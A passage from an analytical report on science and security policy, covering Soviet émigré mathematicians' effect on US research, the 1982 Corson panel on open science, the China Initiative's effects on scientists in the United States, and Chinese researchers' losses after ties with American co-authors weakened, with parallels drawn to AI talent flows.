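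Young mathematicians suffered most. Full overlap with Soviet research raised the chance of giving up publishing by about half across all ages, and the estimates imply that it roughly tripled the chance for those with less than ten years' experience. In 1991 a record 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, and people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty posts. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall in highly cited work but did not produce more of it than before. They may also have been unusual already, since the émigrés could choose their co-authors.

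The country's total output barely changed. Borjas and Doran used each group's record up to 1991 to predict how much it would publish between 1992 and 1999, then compared this with what it actually published.

| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans closest to Soviet fields | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in between | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans furthest from Soviet fields | 901 | 1,253 |
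| Soviet émigrés in the United States | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The shortfall in the total is within the margin of error. Compared with a second prediction that runs to 2008, the total was 284 papers a year higher, also within the margin. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced papers that Americans would have written.

The likely reason is that universities created few new jobs. Doctoral mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the leading departments shrank. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all refused. The German chemists who fled to the United States in the 1930s worked in fields that many American inventors then entered, whereas the Soviet mathematicians joined a profession with a nearly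 fixed number of jobs, so one person's gain was often another's loss.

These results are evidence against the view that openness helps everyone, since young Americans lost careers and the nation's output of papers did not clearly rise. But the United States would not have done better by keeping the émigrés out. It would have published about as many papers, while Russia and its neighbours might have kept several hundred of their strongest mathematicians. By the relative-loss test, American mathematics stayed roughly level while its rival's shrank. An entry ban would not have fully protected young Americans either. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled, but also where mathematicians competed more in international journals, in which people still living in Moscow could now publish too.

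Counting papers may also miss part of the benefit. In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) show that research teams grew most in the areas of mathematics where Soviet work had been strongest, both in the United States and elsewhere. They argue that there was suddenly more to know than one person could master, so specialists had more reason to work together. If they are right, Western mathematics absorbed many new ideas even while the number of papers stayed flat.

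### The American debate of 1982

By the early 1980s American officials worried that knowledge was leaving through university laboratories that welcomed foreign visitors. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to sort unclassified foreign publications, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet agents abroad to a gigantic vacuum cleaner. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists' wish to publish freely was bound to clash with the government's need to keep some information from its enemies.

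The National Academies recorded that government officials had already refused certain foreign visits at short notice, made researchers withdraw papers from international meetings, detained foreign students on their way home, and asked universities to help monitor foreigners on campus.

Inman told a Senate committee in May 1982 that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily useful technology the Soviet Union had acquired from the West (*Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, 1982). He said most of the rest had come from legal purchases and open publications, and "only a small percentage" from direct exchanges between scientists and students. He also said that since the late 1970s these services had put more effort into technologies emerging from universities and research centres.

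The academies set up a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. American intelligence agencies gave it secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances saw more. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had taken a great deal of American technology, some of it with serious military consequences, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of this. It found no documented case of serious damage from open science.

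Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) report in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that every traced loss of military importance had happened outside universities and open exchange. The campus cases mostly involved visitors breaking the terms of their stay, for instance by studying topics outside their agreed field or trying to evade travel limits. Some intelligence officers had treated heavy library use as suspicious, a standard that would have made suspects of most American researchers.

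The panel acknowledged two weaknesses in this finding. First, the government had only recently begun to collect data on such losses, and tracing an idea from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon was close to impossible, so an absence of cases was weak evidence. Second, the government had been screening exchange visitors from Communist countries since the 1950s. A committee formally reviewed about 7% of proposed programmes, found a significant problem in about a third of those (roughly 2% of the total), and usually asked for changes to a visit instead of refusing it. Deutch and colleagues attribute the low losses partly to this screening. The record therefore shows that universities leaked little under light screening, but not how much they would have leaked without it.

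The panel also took seriously the possibility that Soviet collection efforts would shift towards campuses. Intelligence officials saw a clear trend in that direction and expected it to grow as the government closed other routes. The panel would not yet draw conclusions from their forecast, partly because the other routes were still wide open. It accepted, though, that universities could become a much better target if they moved further into applied work such as microelectronics.

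The panel worried most about tacit knowledge, especially the "recipe" for turning a scientific principle into a product, which visitors could learn only by working in a laboratory for a long time. Even with that knowledge, the Soviet Union might not have gained much quickly, because its weapons designers were conservative and worked in tightly closed groups. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982) examined how they worked, in a study for the panel at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

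The panel recommended no limits on access to university research, or on communication about it, unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
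- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

A technology had to meet all four criteria to justify control, and few did. Research on monoclonal antibodies, proteins that laboratories design to bind to a single target, was moving fast but promised no significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses, but the science was changing too slowly to give the Soviet Union a quick gain. It was also the field of Qian, whom the government had held for five years. Parts of microelectronics were the clearest case for control.

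Even there, the panel wanted only mild measures for research that did not need to be classified. Under its proposal, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project it funded, but it could not keep them out of classrooms or buildings or ask universities to spy on them. It could have 60 days to comment on a manuscript but could not order changes. The National Academies also asked the government to record and tabulate each of its restrictions so that officials could judge their effects over time.

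These rules rested on a strategy the panel called "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States would stay ahead by inventing faster than its rival could copy. The panel's main example was the transistor. Information about it spread freely in the early 1950s, and American companies went on to build a dominant electronics industry. The National Academies admitted that the policy carried a risk, but thought it acceptable because American industry could turn new science into products faster than Soviet industry could. Nobody tested the panel's forecast that tighter controls would slow American science.

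### How far the cases resemble AI

The bet on speed is weaker against China than it was against the Soviet Union. Soviet designers were slow to use new science, while Chinese AI companies quickly turn published methods into competitive products. But stopping individuals is also less useful, because companies that already have capable teams gain less from each new arrival. In the 1950s, a few hundred returnees could fill a quarter of an important grade at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whereas China now trains large numbers of AI researchers at home.

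Someone like Qian could still matter, because an experienced laboratory head's judgement stays useful after a delay long enough to make a training recipe obsolete. Governments considering a ban on one person's departure would have to know whether that person's knowledge is mainly judgement or recipes.

The Soviet experience is a poor guide to how the present travel approvals will affect Chinese AI. Soviet mathematicians lived with controls on letters, journals and conferences for most of seventy years, whereas the Chinese approvals reportedly apply to leading staff and leave researchers free to read foreign papers and publish their own. The case of the refuseniks, Soviet citizens who were denied permission to emigrate, is a more relevant warning that a state can keep a scientist in the country and still lose the scientist's work.

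AI companies have been expanding and competing for staff, so their researchers may not suffer the losses that American mathematicians did. Similar losses could occur in university departments with few posts and in any laboratory where researchers share a fixed amount of computing power, because a newcomer there might take resources from a colleague just as the émigrés took university chairs.

Corson's conditions fit AI well, apart from the last. The field moves fast, its methods have civilian and military uses, and a training recipe is a production technique in the panel's sense. It is uncertain whether one more recipe would give a rival a significant military advantage. But the United States is clearly not the only source of most AI knowledge, since Chinese companies publish their methods and release strong open-weight models. The last condition could still hold for unpublished methods inside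 the leading American companies. In 1982, Inman had a similar worry about commercial firms. Soviet interest in them alarmed him most, because he thought their security was too weak to stop foreign agents.

The largest difference is in how much the restrictions hurt the United States. In 1982 the country was receiving several thousand Soviet visitors a year on exchanges of all kinds, and American laboratories could have managed without them. Excluding Chinese scientists today would remove many of the people doing the research.

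## What did the China Initiative do to scientists in the United States?

Between 2018 and 2022, the Justice Department and the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists in the United States over their dealings with China. Prosecutors charged only about two dozen academics, but a much larger group began to publish less, win less grant money and leave the country more often. There is good evidence for each of these changes, but it is harder to show how much the investigations contributed to them.

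### Criminal cases and grant investigations

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018, declaring "enough is enough". The programme was meant to address threats to "universities and research institutions" as well as to defence and intelligence targets (Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*).

The department justified the initiative with figures from its own caseload. About 80% of its prosecutions for economic espionage (stealing trade secrets for a foreign government) involved alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60% of all its trade secret cases had some link to China. The House Appropriations Committee, which drafts federal spending bills, repeated these figures in 2025 in a passage that Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, quote in a letter opposing it. The figures are a fair reason to take Chinese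 espionage seriously, but they cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring and do not separate universities from companies. Corson's panel had made that distinction in 1982 and traced very little of the Soviet Union's gains to universities.

Chu and Hirono write that the Justice Department never formally explained how it decided which cases belonged to the Initiative and published no data on them. As a result, there is no official count of how many cases alleged espionage and how many alleged a failure to disclose foreign ties. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) counts 77 cases, using a list compiled by MIT Technology Review. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reports that about 90% of the cases involved ethnically Chinese people and that only about a quarter led to convictions, usually on much lesser charges. The low conviction rate is weaker evidence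 against the Initiative than it looks, because the Initiative also covered hacking, and hackers who stay in China may never appear in an American court.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that about 150 academic scientists were under open investigation and two dozen faced criminal charges. Most of these cases concerned "research integrity", mainly failure to disclose links with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. Chu and Hirono say that such cases grew in number as the programme went on, and Thorp saw very little evidence that any trade secrets had reached China. Leaving a Chinese post off a form is a different offence from passing on secrets, though funders have good reason to want the information, since a professor paid by two governments for the same work may be cheating one of them.

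A failed prosecution could still do lasting harm. Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year after his arrest, prosecutors dropped every charge. According to *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), he has since moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

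The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran a separate inquiry that reached more academics. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. The NIH later contacted universities about hundreds of scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) counts 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions among the cases disclosed by July 2021. The inquiry formally covered every foreign country, but 90% of these cases concerned money or activities in China. Some of the scientists lost their grants or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 a later director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian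 American researchers.

### The end of the Initiative and attempts to revive it

The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022, partly because of concerns about racial and ethnic bias. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, replaced it with a strategy against hostile states in general. Prosecutors in his division would assess the evidence of intent and the link to national or economic security. In early 2024, Alabama Public Radio reported that the FBI still had more than 2,000 cases related to China.

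Republicans in the House of Representatives have tried several times to bring the programme back. In September 2025 the Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package. In the accompanying report, the committee called the closure "deeply irresponsible" and directed the Justice Department to set up an office against Chinese espionage in businesses, research institutions and universities. Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, said this was necessary to counter technology theft (Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 civil rights and Asian American groups objected. In its summary of the following year's bill, the committee promises to continue "research security efforts" but does not list a revival (House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related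 Agencies Appropriations Bill*). A separate House bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act*, would create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department and develop a strategy for dealing with researchers in laboratories and universities who pass technology to China.

Prosecutors can open cases without a named programme. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said that the country was in "an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). He described a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Officials had searched the homes of some of the people he was dealing with and stopped others at the border. One lawyer's caseload is a poor sample of the country, but it can include investigations that never become public,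 which a count of prosecutions leaves out.

### Who the researchers compared

Four teams have tried to measure what happened to scientists in these years. Jia and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared US-based scientists who had co-authors in China with those who had co-authors only in other foreign countries. Flynn and colleagues compared people with Chinese names with everyone else. Xie and colleagues counted the scientists who left and surveyed some of those who stayed.

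| Study | Group affected | Comparison group | Change dated from | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 life scientists with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2019 | 2021 |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 grant-holding scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2019 | 2023 |
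| Flynn and colleagues, researchers | 45,177 researchers with Chinese names | 228,139 similar researchers without | 2016 | 2019 |
| Flynn and colleagues, students | Doctoral students with Chinese names, 16% of a sample of 129,223 | The rest of the sample | 2016 | 2019 |
| Xie and colleagues | 19,955 scientists with Chinese surnames who left the country | None | 2018 | 2021 |

The studies also cover different periods. Flynn and colleagues' data end before the pandemic, so closed borders and laboratories cannot explain their results. But the period in which they measure change starts two years before the Initiative, so their results reflect the whole deterioration in relations between the United States and China. Jia and colleagues and Li and colleagues start with the investigations, and their data run through the pandemic.

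### Papers and citations

Jia and colleagues chose the life sciences because the NIH funds that field. They followed scientists who lead research, identified mainly as the last authors of papers, and counted citations to the work each scientist published in a given year. For scientists with Chinese co-authors, the work published in each year of 2015–18 averaged 384 citations, compared with 147 for 2019–21. Most of that fall occurred because other researchers have had less time to cite recent papers. The comparison group's average also fell, from 114 to 48. Scientists with Chinese co-authors kept 38% of their earlier level and the comparison group kept 42%, a relative shortfall of about 9%.

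After controlling for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimate the shortfall at about 10%. The number of papers in medicine and the life sciences fell by only 2%. Scientists with Chinese co-authors did not make up the loss by working more with colleagues in other countries. The fall was similar at universities with a known investigation and at those without one.

Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers became worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 researchers in China gave a smaller share of their citations to American papers, compared with British ones. American scientists who work with people in China probably have more readers there than their colleagues do, so this change could explain part of the shortfall.

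The pandemic is the main difficulty for this study, because the border closures of 2020 would have hurt scientists with Chinese co-authors anyway. Jia and colleagues respond that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and that excluding papers about COVID-19 changes little. They also found a larger fall in fields that depend more on NIH money, which border closures would not obviously cause. Fields with more collaboration between American and Chinese scientists suffered more too, but the pandemic would have had the same effect. The early start is also a little hard to explain, because many papers published in 2019 must have reported work that was under way before Collins wrote to universities in August 2018. Scientists could have dropped projects out of fear that quickly, but the effect on publications would take longer to appear.

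Flynn and colleagues found a larger effect on the number of papers. They matched each researcher with a Chinese name to researchers with non-Chinese names and similar records up to 2012, including similar numbers of co-authors in China. From 2016 to 2019, the researchers with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than the comparison would predict, and about 11% fewer in American journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing altogether, an estimated increase of about 1,858 people. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of 92,197 missing papers is less reliable because it treats every paper as the work of one author.

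The result depends on software that estimates ethnicity from names. It groups a student from Beijing with a Singaporean and with an American whose great-grandparents emigrated from Guangdong, and it misses anyone of Chinese descent with a name like Miller. Random errors make the measured gap smaller than the true one, since each group then includes people who belong in the other. Errors that change over time would be a bigger problem. Many Chinese scientists have the same name in Roman letters, so a database may merge two careers or split one, and better matching over time could look like a change in output.

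Jia and colleagues also used surnames to classify scientists as Asian or not, and their results fit poorly with an effect on everyone of Chinese origin. Among scientists with Chinese co-authors, citations fell about as much for Asians as for others, though Asians lost more on papers funded by the NIH or Chinese funders. Among scientists without Chinese co-authors, Asians gained about 9% in citations relative to others after 2018. The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because "Asian" also covers people of Indian and Korean descent, and because any loss between 2016 and 2018 would already be in Jia and colleagues' baseline. But there is little sign in the medical data that a Chinese name alone was enough to damage a career after 2018.

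### Grants and research topics

Li and colleagues studied scientists in the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics who had led at least one grant, and matched those with Chinese co-authors to similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came from elsewhere. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8%, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Other funders may have made up part of the loss.

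Grant award records do not show who applied, so the agencies may have rejected more of these scientists, or the scientists may have stopped applying. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that many stopped applying. Of the respondents who had held federal grants, 45% said they now wished to avoid applying for them. Of those, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Avoiding federal money was a sensible precaution, because most of the academic prosecutions rested on grant applications. Xie and colleagues also cite signs that applications to the National Science Foundation, another large federal funder, fell by 28% among Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% overall. Most of that decade came before the Initiative, so these figures are only weak evidence that it discouraged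 applications.

Some of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed said they felt they had to give up either their federal grants or their projects in China. They could legally keep both, but the rules kept changing, and a reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Two of the 12 had lost their NIH funding for several years because of the investigations, and one of those two had almost entirely closed the laboratory.

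Many scientists changed research topics. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals a scientist cited in each new paper with those they had cited before. From 2019 onwards, scientists with Chinese co-authors moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group. They were already doing so before they won any new grant, which makes it less likely that new funding alone explains the change.

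Changing research topics seemed to protect funding. Among scientists who changed topic, those with Chinese co-authors received about as much federal money as the comparison group, while those who kept their old topics received less. This does not prove that the change itself helped, because scientists choose whether to switch, and those who can do it well might have won grants anyway. Li and colleagues also found that work on a new topic tends to attract fewer citations. An expert on heat transfer in semiconductors, for example, knows much less than the specialists when she takes up a different problem.

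Li and colleagues found no such protection for early-career scientists or for scientists of Asian descent. In high-risk fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who changed topic lost even more. The study defined a field as high-risk if an above-average share of its scientists stopped publishing, so some of that harm follows from the definition. But the list also matches fields that policy reports treat as sensitive. If the result is right, the Initiative did the most damage to American careers in the fields where the government most wanted to stay ahead.

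According to Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists were among the faculty most likely to say they would avoid federal grants. That matters more for university research on AI than for AI companies, which fund their own research and don't have to fill in the forms that caused most of the trouble. Flynn and colleagues also cite a study by Suzan Sim and A-Sung Hong, who found that tensions between the United States and China led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies to work harder. The losses at universities may therefore not reflect what happened inside companies.

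### Students who went elsewhere

To study people who had not yet published, Flynn and colleagues used the CVs that academics post on ORCID, a public register of researchers. Among 129,223 people who started a doctorate in science, engineering, mathematics or medicine between 2008 and 2019, they tested whether those with Chinese names had become less likely than others to start one in the United States. They controlled separately for the country where each student earned an earlier degree.

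After 2016 the chance that a Chinese student would start an American doctorate fell by 3.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the 24% average across all the students. By 2018 the gap had reached about five points. The students appear to have gone to other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose by 2.2 points. Enrolment at Chinese universities did not rise, which is evidence against the idea that the students stayed at home because those universities had improved. The paper's rough estimate is that the tensions kept about 5,760 Chinese students from starting American doctorates between 2016 and 2019.

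The fall was larger, 5.7 points, among students whose earlier degree came from a university ranked in the top tenth. Those students probably had the most options, as did the highly cited inventors who left Michigan over non-compete clauses. A government that makes its universities less welcoming may lose many of the best applicants even if it loses few overall.

Graduates with Chinese names became less likely to stay in the United States, though the effect is smaller. In a second sample of 50,890 people with US degrees, 85% found their first job in the country. After 2016, the chance of doing so fell by 3.6 percentage points, or 4%, for graduates with Chinese names compared with others. Graduates with Indian names showed no such decline, so it is unlikely that prospects simply worsened for all foreign graduates.

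ORCID is not a random sample, because researchers choose whether to create a profile and fill it in, and those who do tend to publish more and win more grants. Flynn and colleagues checked one result against official figures. Their sample implies that 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates stayed in the United States in 2012, the same share that the National Science Foundation reported. The exact size of the fall among all students is less certain than its direction.

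### Scientists who left

The best-known figure about the Initiative is that departures rose by 75% after it began. It comes from the 2023 version of *Caught in the Crossfire*, and *Reverse Brain Drain*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, explains the method. Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American address and later from a foreign one. They found 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021.

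Unlike the other estimates, this one has no comparison group. Departures had been rising for years before the Initiative, partly because there were more Chinese scientists in the country. If the number had grown at a constant rate from 900 to 2,621, it would have risen by about a third every three years, so the 75% increase probably includes a good deal of growth that would have happened anyway. The early version of the paper shows that the number of returning scientists grew faster after 2018 in most fields, but more slowly among junior life scientists.

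China was also recruiting scientists. Years before the Initiative began, its government had set up the Thousand Talents programme to bring senior academics home, and it also ran a version for younger ones. Xie and colleagues list the attractions of returning, including generous research budgets, high pay and prestige, and good students and collaborators. This recruitment could explain a rise in departures even without the Initiative.

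The destinations of departing scientists help to separate China's attractions from American pressure. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021, and their number roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760. Departures to all other countries rose from about 470 to 860. Chinese salaries cannot explain that second increase. Part of it reflects the growing number of Chinese scientists, but some of those who left had presumably found the United States less attractive. The much faster growth in moves to China is consistent with both China's attractions and American pressure, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

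Song-Chun Zhu's career shows the same difficulty. Zhu, a leading computer scientist, directed a centre for vision and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then returned to China, where he became dean of a new institute for AI at Peking University. An article that spread on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending him back, but the deanship alone might have been enough to make him return.

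Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to move abroad after 2018 than scientists with other foreign co-authors, though they call this evidence only suggestive. Too few scientists moved to affect the study's results on papers and citations.

Other scientists left research without necessarily leaving the country. Li and colleagues counted a scientist as having left if the person published nothing for three years in a row. Until 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors stayed active at the same rate as the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still active, compared with 95% of the comparison group. People of Asian descent made up 56% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors, but 64% of the scientists in that group who stopped publishing.

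### Fear among people nobody had investigated

Flynn and colleagues argue that most of the damage came from a chilling effect, not enforcement. Seventy-seven prosecutions, or even several hundred NIH letters, were too few to directly reduce the output of 45,000 people. But each case was a warning to everyone who resembled the accused, and people could act on it without anyone contacting them.

The changes in enrolment, publishing and staying in the United States began in 2016, when Trump was campaigning for president and describing China as an economic threat. The Initiative, stricter visas for some Chinese students and the trade war all came in 2018. Student visa refusals did not jump in 2016 for Chinese applicants relative to other foreign applicants.

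Output also fell among researchers whom the policies did not target. Researchers with Chinese names who had no co-authors, grants or earlier addresses in China, and who did not cite Chinese research, lost about as much output as those with such links. Researchers with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, most of them probably born in America, published 5.5% less. Students with no earlier education in China became 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose an American doctorate, compared with 3.9 points for those who had studied in China. A law that applies only to Chinese citizens would not have covered most of these people.

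The whole fall in enrolment occurred at universities in Republican-leaning states, where Chinese students were expected to feel less welcome. Two universities supplied figures on applications. At the one in a Republican-leaning state, applications from China fell by about a third relative to those from other places, while at the one in a Democratic-leaning state they did not fall. Students apply before any visa officer sees their papers, so this too looks like choice rather than exclusion. But the application figures come from only two universities. Universities in the two groups of states may also differ in reputation, and Chinese students with better options elsewhere could have given up the less famous ones first.

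Surveys confirm that the fear was real. A 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li, which Flynn and colleagues cite, found that 50.7% of Chinese scientists in the United States had considerable fear of government surveillance, against 11.7% of other scientists. Xie and colleagues questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
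- 65% worried about collaborating with China.
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
- 42% were afraid of conducting research.
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

These percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an association that grew out of Gang Chen's case, and they could not draw a random sample because no national list of such scientists exists. They warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and that respondents may have given the answers they thought the survey's sponsors wanted. Two similar surveys had similar results, but they may have attracted the same kinds of people. Thinking about leaving also doesn't mean a scientist will leave, and Xie and colleagues say that very few have returned to China relative to the number of Chinese scientists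 in the United States.

The respondents had other fears besides the Initiative. When Xie and colleagues asked why people felt unsafe, 67% named government investigations and 65% named anti-Asian hate and violence, which had grown during the pandemic. About 83% had been insulted outside work in the past year. Statistical tests showed that such insults made people more likely to consider leaving, but fear of doing research also mattered.

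The interviews by Jia and colleagues show how fear could reduce output. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some had depended on laboratories and machines in China, and many had found graduate students through their collaborators there. Two thought their best work had come from these partnerships. The few who had noticed little effect were not of Chinese descent. Flynn and colleagues think a loss of students may also have hurt professors with Chinese names more than others, because Chinese students often choose advisers who share their background. If so, part of the fall in output among people with no links to China came from having fewer students rather than from fear.

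The early start of the decline remains the weakest part of the argument that politics caused it. Most students who began a doctorate in the autumn of 2016 had applied by that January, before the first presidential primary, though they accepted their offers in the spring. Most papers published in 2016 reported research from earlier years. Campaign speeches could hardly have changed enrollment or publications so quickly. The decline deepened in each later year, when politics is a more plausible cause, but something else may have started it.

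The decline among people with Chinese names began in 2016, before the Initiative, so the Initiative cannot have caused all of it. It is a more likely cause of the losses suffered by scientists with Chinese co-authors. Studies by Jia and colleagues and by Li and colleagues found that these scientists kept pace with their peers until 2018 and fell behind from 2019, soon after the investigations began. The two patterns fit an early, general loss of confidence among ethnically Chinese scientists, followed by a more specific penalty for having worked with China. The pandemic makes the size of that penalty uncertain. Researchers, including Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, also disagree about whether Chinese research lost more than American research.

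## Did cutting ties slow Chinese research?

Chinese scientists who had worked closely with Americans produced less influential work after 2018 than similar colleagues did. The loss for China as a whole was probably modest and may have been no larger than the American loss. The main evidence comes from the economists Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, who first reported it in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (2024) and revised the paper as *Scientific Isolation?* (2025). The main estimates are identical in both versions, but the team's description of their size changed a great deal.

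### Chinese researchers who worked with Americans

Aghion and colleagues started with 333,173 researchers with Chinese names who were working in China before the restrictions. They scored how heavily each one relied on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012, giving more weight to papers with more citations. A researcher would score 0.45 with two papers, one with 90 citations and half its authors in the United States, and one with 10 citations and no American authors. The average score was 0.03.

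The affected group is the 23,662 researchers who scored in the top tenth for reliance on American co-authors and had no European co-authors. The comparison group is the 17,858 researchers who scored similarly high for reliance on Europeans and had no American co-authors. The study follows both groups from 2013 to 2021 and uses 2015 as the baseline, because scientists may have expected trouble once Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

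This design handles the pandemic better than the studies of American scientists do, because both groups lived in China and lost the chance to visit their foreign partners in 2020. Both also faced a new Chinese policy of March 2020, described by Flynn and colleagues, that stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. However, 25% of the affected researchers worked in the health sciences, against 14% of the others. Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison researchers who most resembled the affected ones. They cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of other American measures of 2018, such as the NIH inquiry, and they use "China Initiative" to refer to all of them.

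After 2018, the affected researchers' joint papers with Americans fell by about 7%, and citations to those papers by about 14%, relative to the other group's work with Europeans. They mostly kept their long-standing American partners but found fewer new ones. Before the change, 24% of them published with a new American co-author in an average year, and this share fell by about two percentage points.

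They replaced their lost American co-authors with people from elsewhere who had weaker citation records. The average h-index of their co-authors fell by about 3% and had not recovered by 2021. (A scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each.)

The affected researchers' own output also fell behind:

- The number of papers fell by about 2%.
- Citations fell by about 6%, or four a year from an average of 64.
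- Papers in the most cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%.
- Papers that were themselves among the most cited 1% fell by about 14%.

Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published nearly as much as before, but fewer of their papers were outstanding. The loss was also larger than the Americans' share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors is American, one might expect a Chinese co-author who loses that partner to lose about a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the total loss of top-journal papers was four times that proportional loss, equivalent in this example to losing the whole paper. One possible reason is that an American partner also brings equipment, ideas and introductions to other scientists.

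### Who lost most

Aghion and colleagues conclude that the best researchers suffered most. They split the sample into thirds by the citations each person had received up to 2012. They estimated the following falls, as percentages of each third's earlier average.

| Citations up to 2012 | Fall in papers | Fall in citations | Fall in top-journal papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 3% | 6% | 22% |
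| Middle third | 4% | 6% | 30% |
| Highest third | 7% | 13% | 15% |

The conclusion that the strongest researchers lost the most holds for papers and citations. For top-journal papers, it holds only in absolute numbers, because the strongest researchers had many more such papers to lose. They lost the smallest share of them. The estimates also show a larger percentage fall in top-journal papers for each third of the researchers than for the whole sample, which could not happen if the overall figure were a simple average of the thirds. The team weighted the comparison group separately for each third, which may explain the discrepancy, but the percentages for the thirds are less reliable than the overall result.

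Losses were larger in fields that Americans dominated. Researchers in those fields have few equally strong partners outside the United States, which would explain why finding new co-authors did not make up for the loss. Overall paper output fell most in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering.

The American partner's role also mattered. In most sciences the last author on a paper is the senior scientist who runs the laboratory, and the middle authors helped with parts of the work. Chinese researchers whose American partners had usually been last authors published 23% fewer top-journal papers, while those whose partners had usually been middle authors had no measurable decline. This fits the idea that senior scientists pass on judgement as well as sharing the work. However, the first group's citations and top-journal papers were already following different trends from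 those of its comparison group before 2018, which weakens the evidence.

### Is the loss 13% or 6%?

In the abstract of the 2024 version, the fall in citations was 13%, and many readers will have seen that number first. In the results of the same paper, it was about 6% of the earlier average, which matches the table's drop of 3.9 citations from 63.6. The 2025 abstract has the lower figure, and the same revision changed the fall in top-journal papers from 12% to 9%. The team doesn't explain the 13%. It matches the loss among the highest third of researchers, but this may be a coincidence.

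Even the 6% figure has a weakness, because the citation measure fails the test for parallel trends before 2018. If the groups had been following the same trend, gaps as large as those the team found in that period would appear by chance only about six times in a thousand. Some of the later gap may therefore have been developing before 2018.

When Aghion and colleagues divided each researcher's citations by the average for papers from the same year, the earlier trends matched and the estimated fall was about 5%. The same was true when they counted only citations from Chinese papers, so Americans ignoring Chinese work cannot be the whole explanation. But in the team's table, the average number of citations from Chinese papers is higher than the average from all papers, which is impossible unless they counted the two differently.

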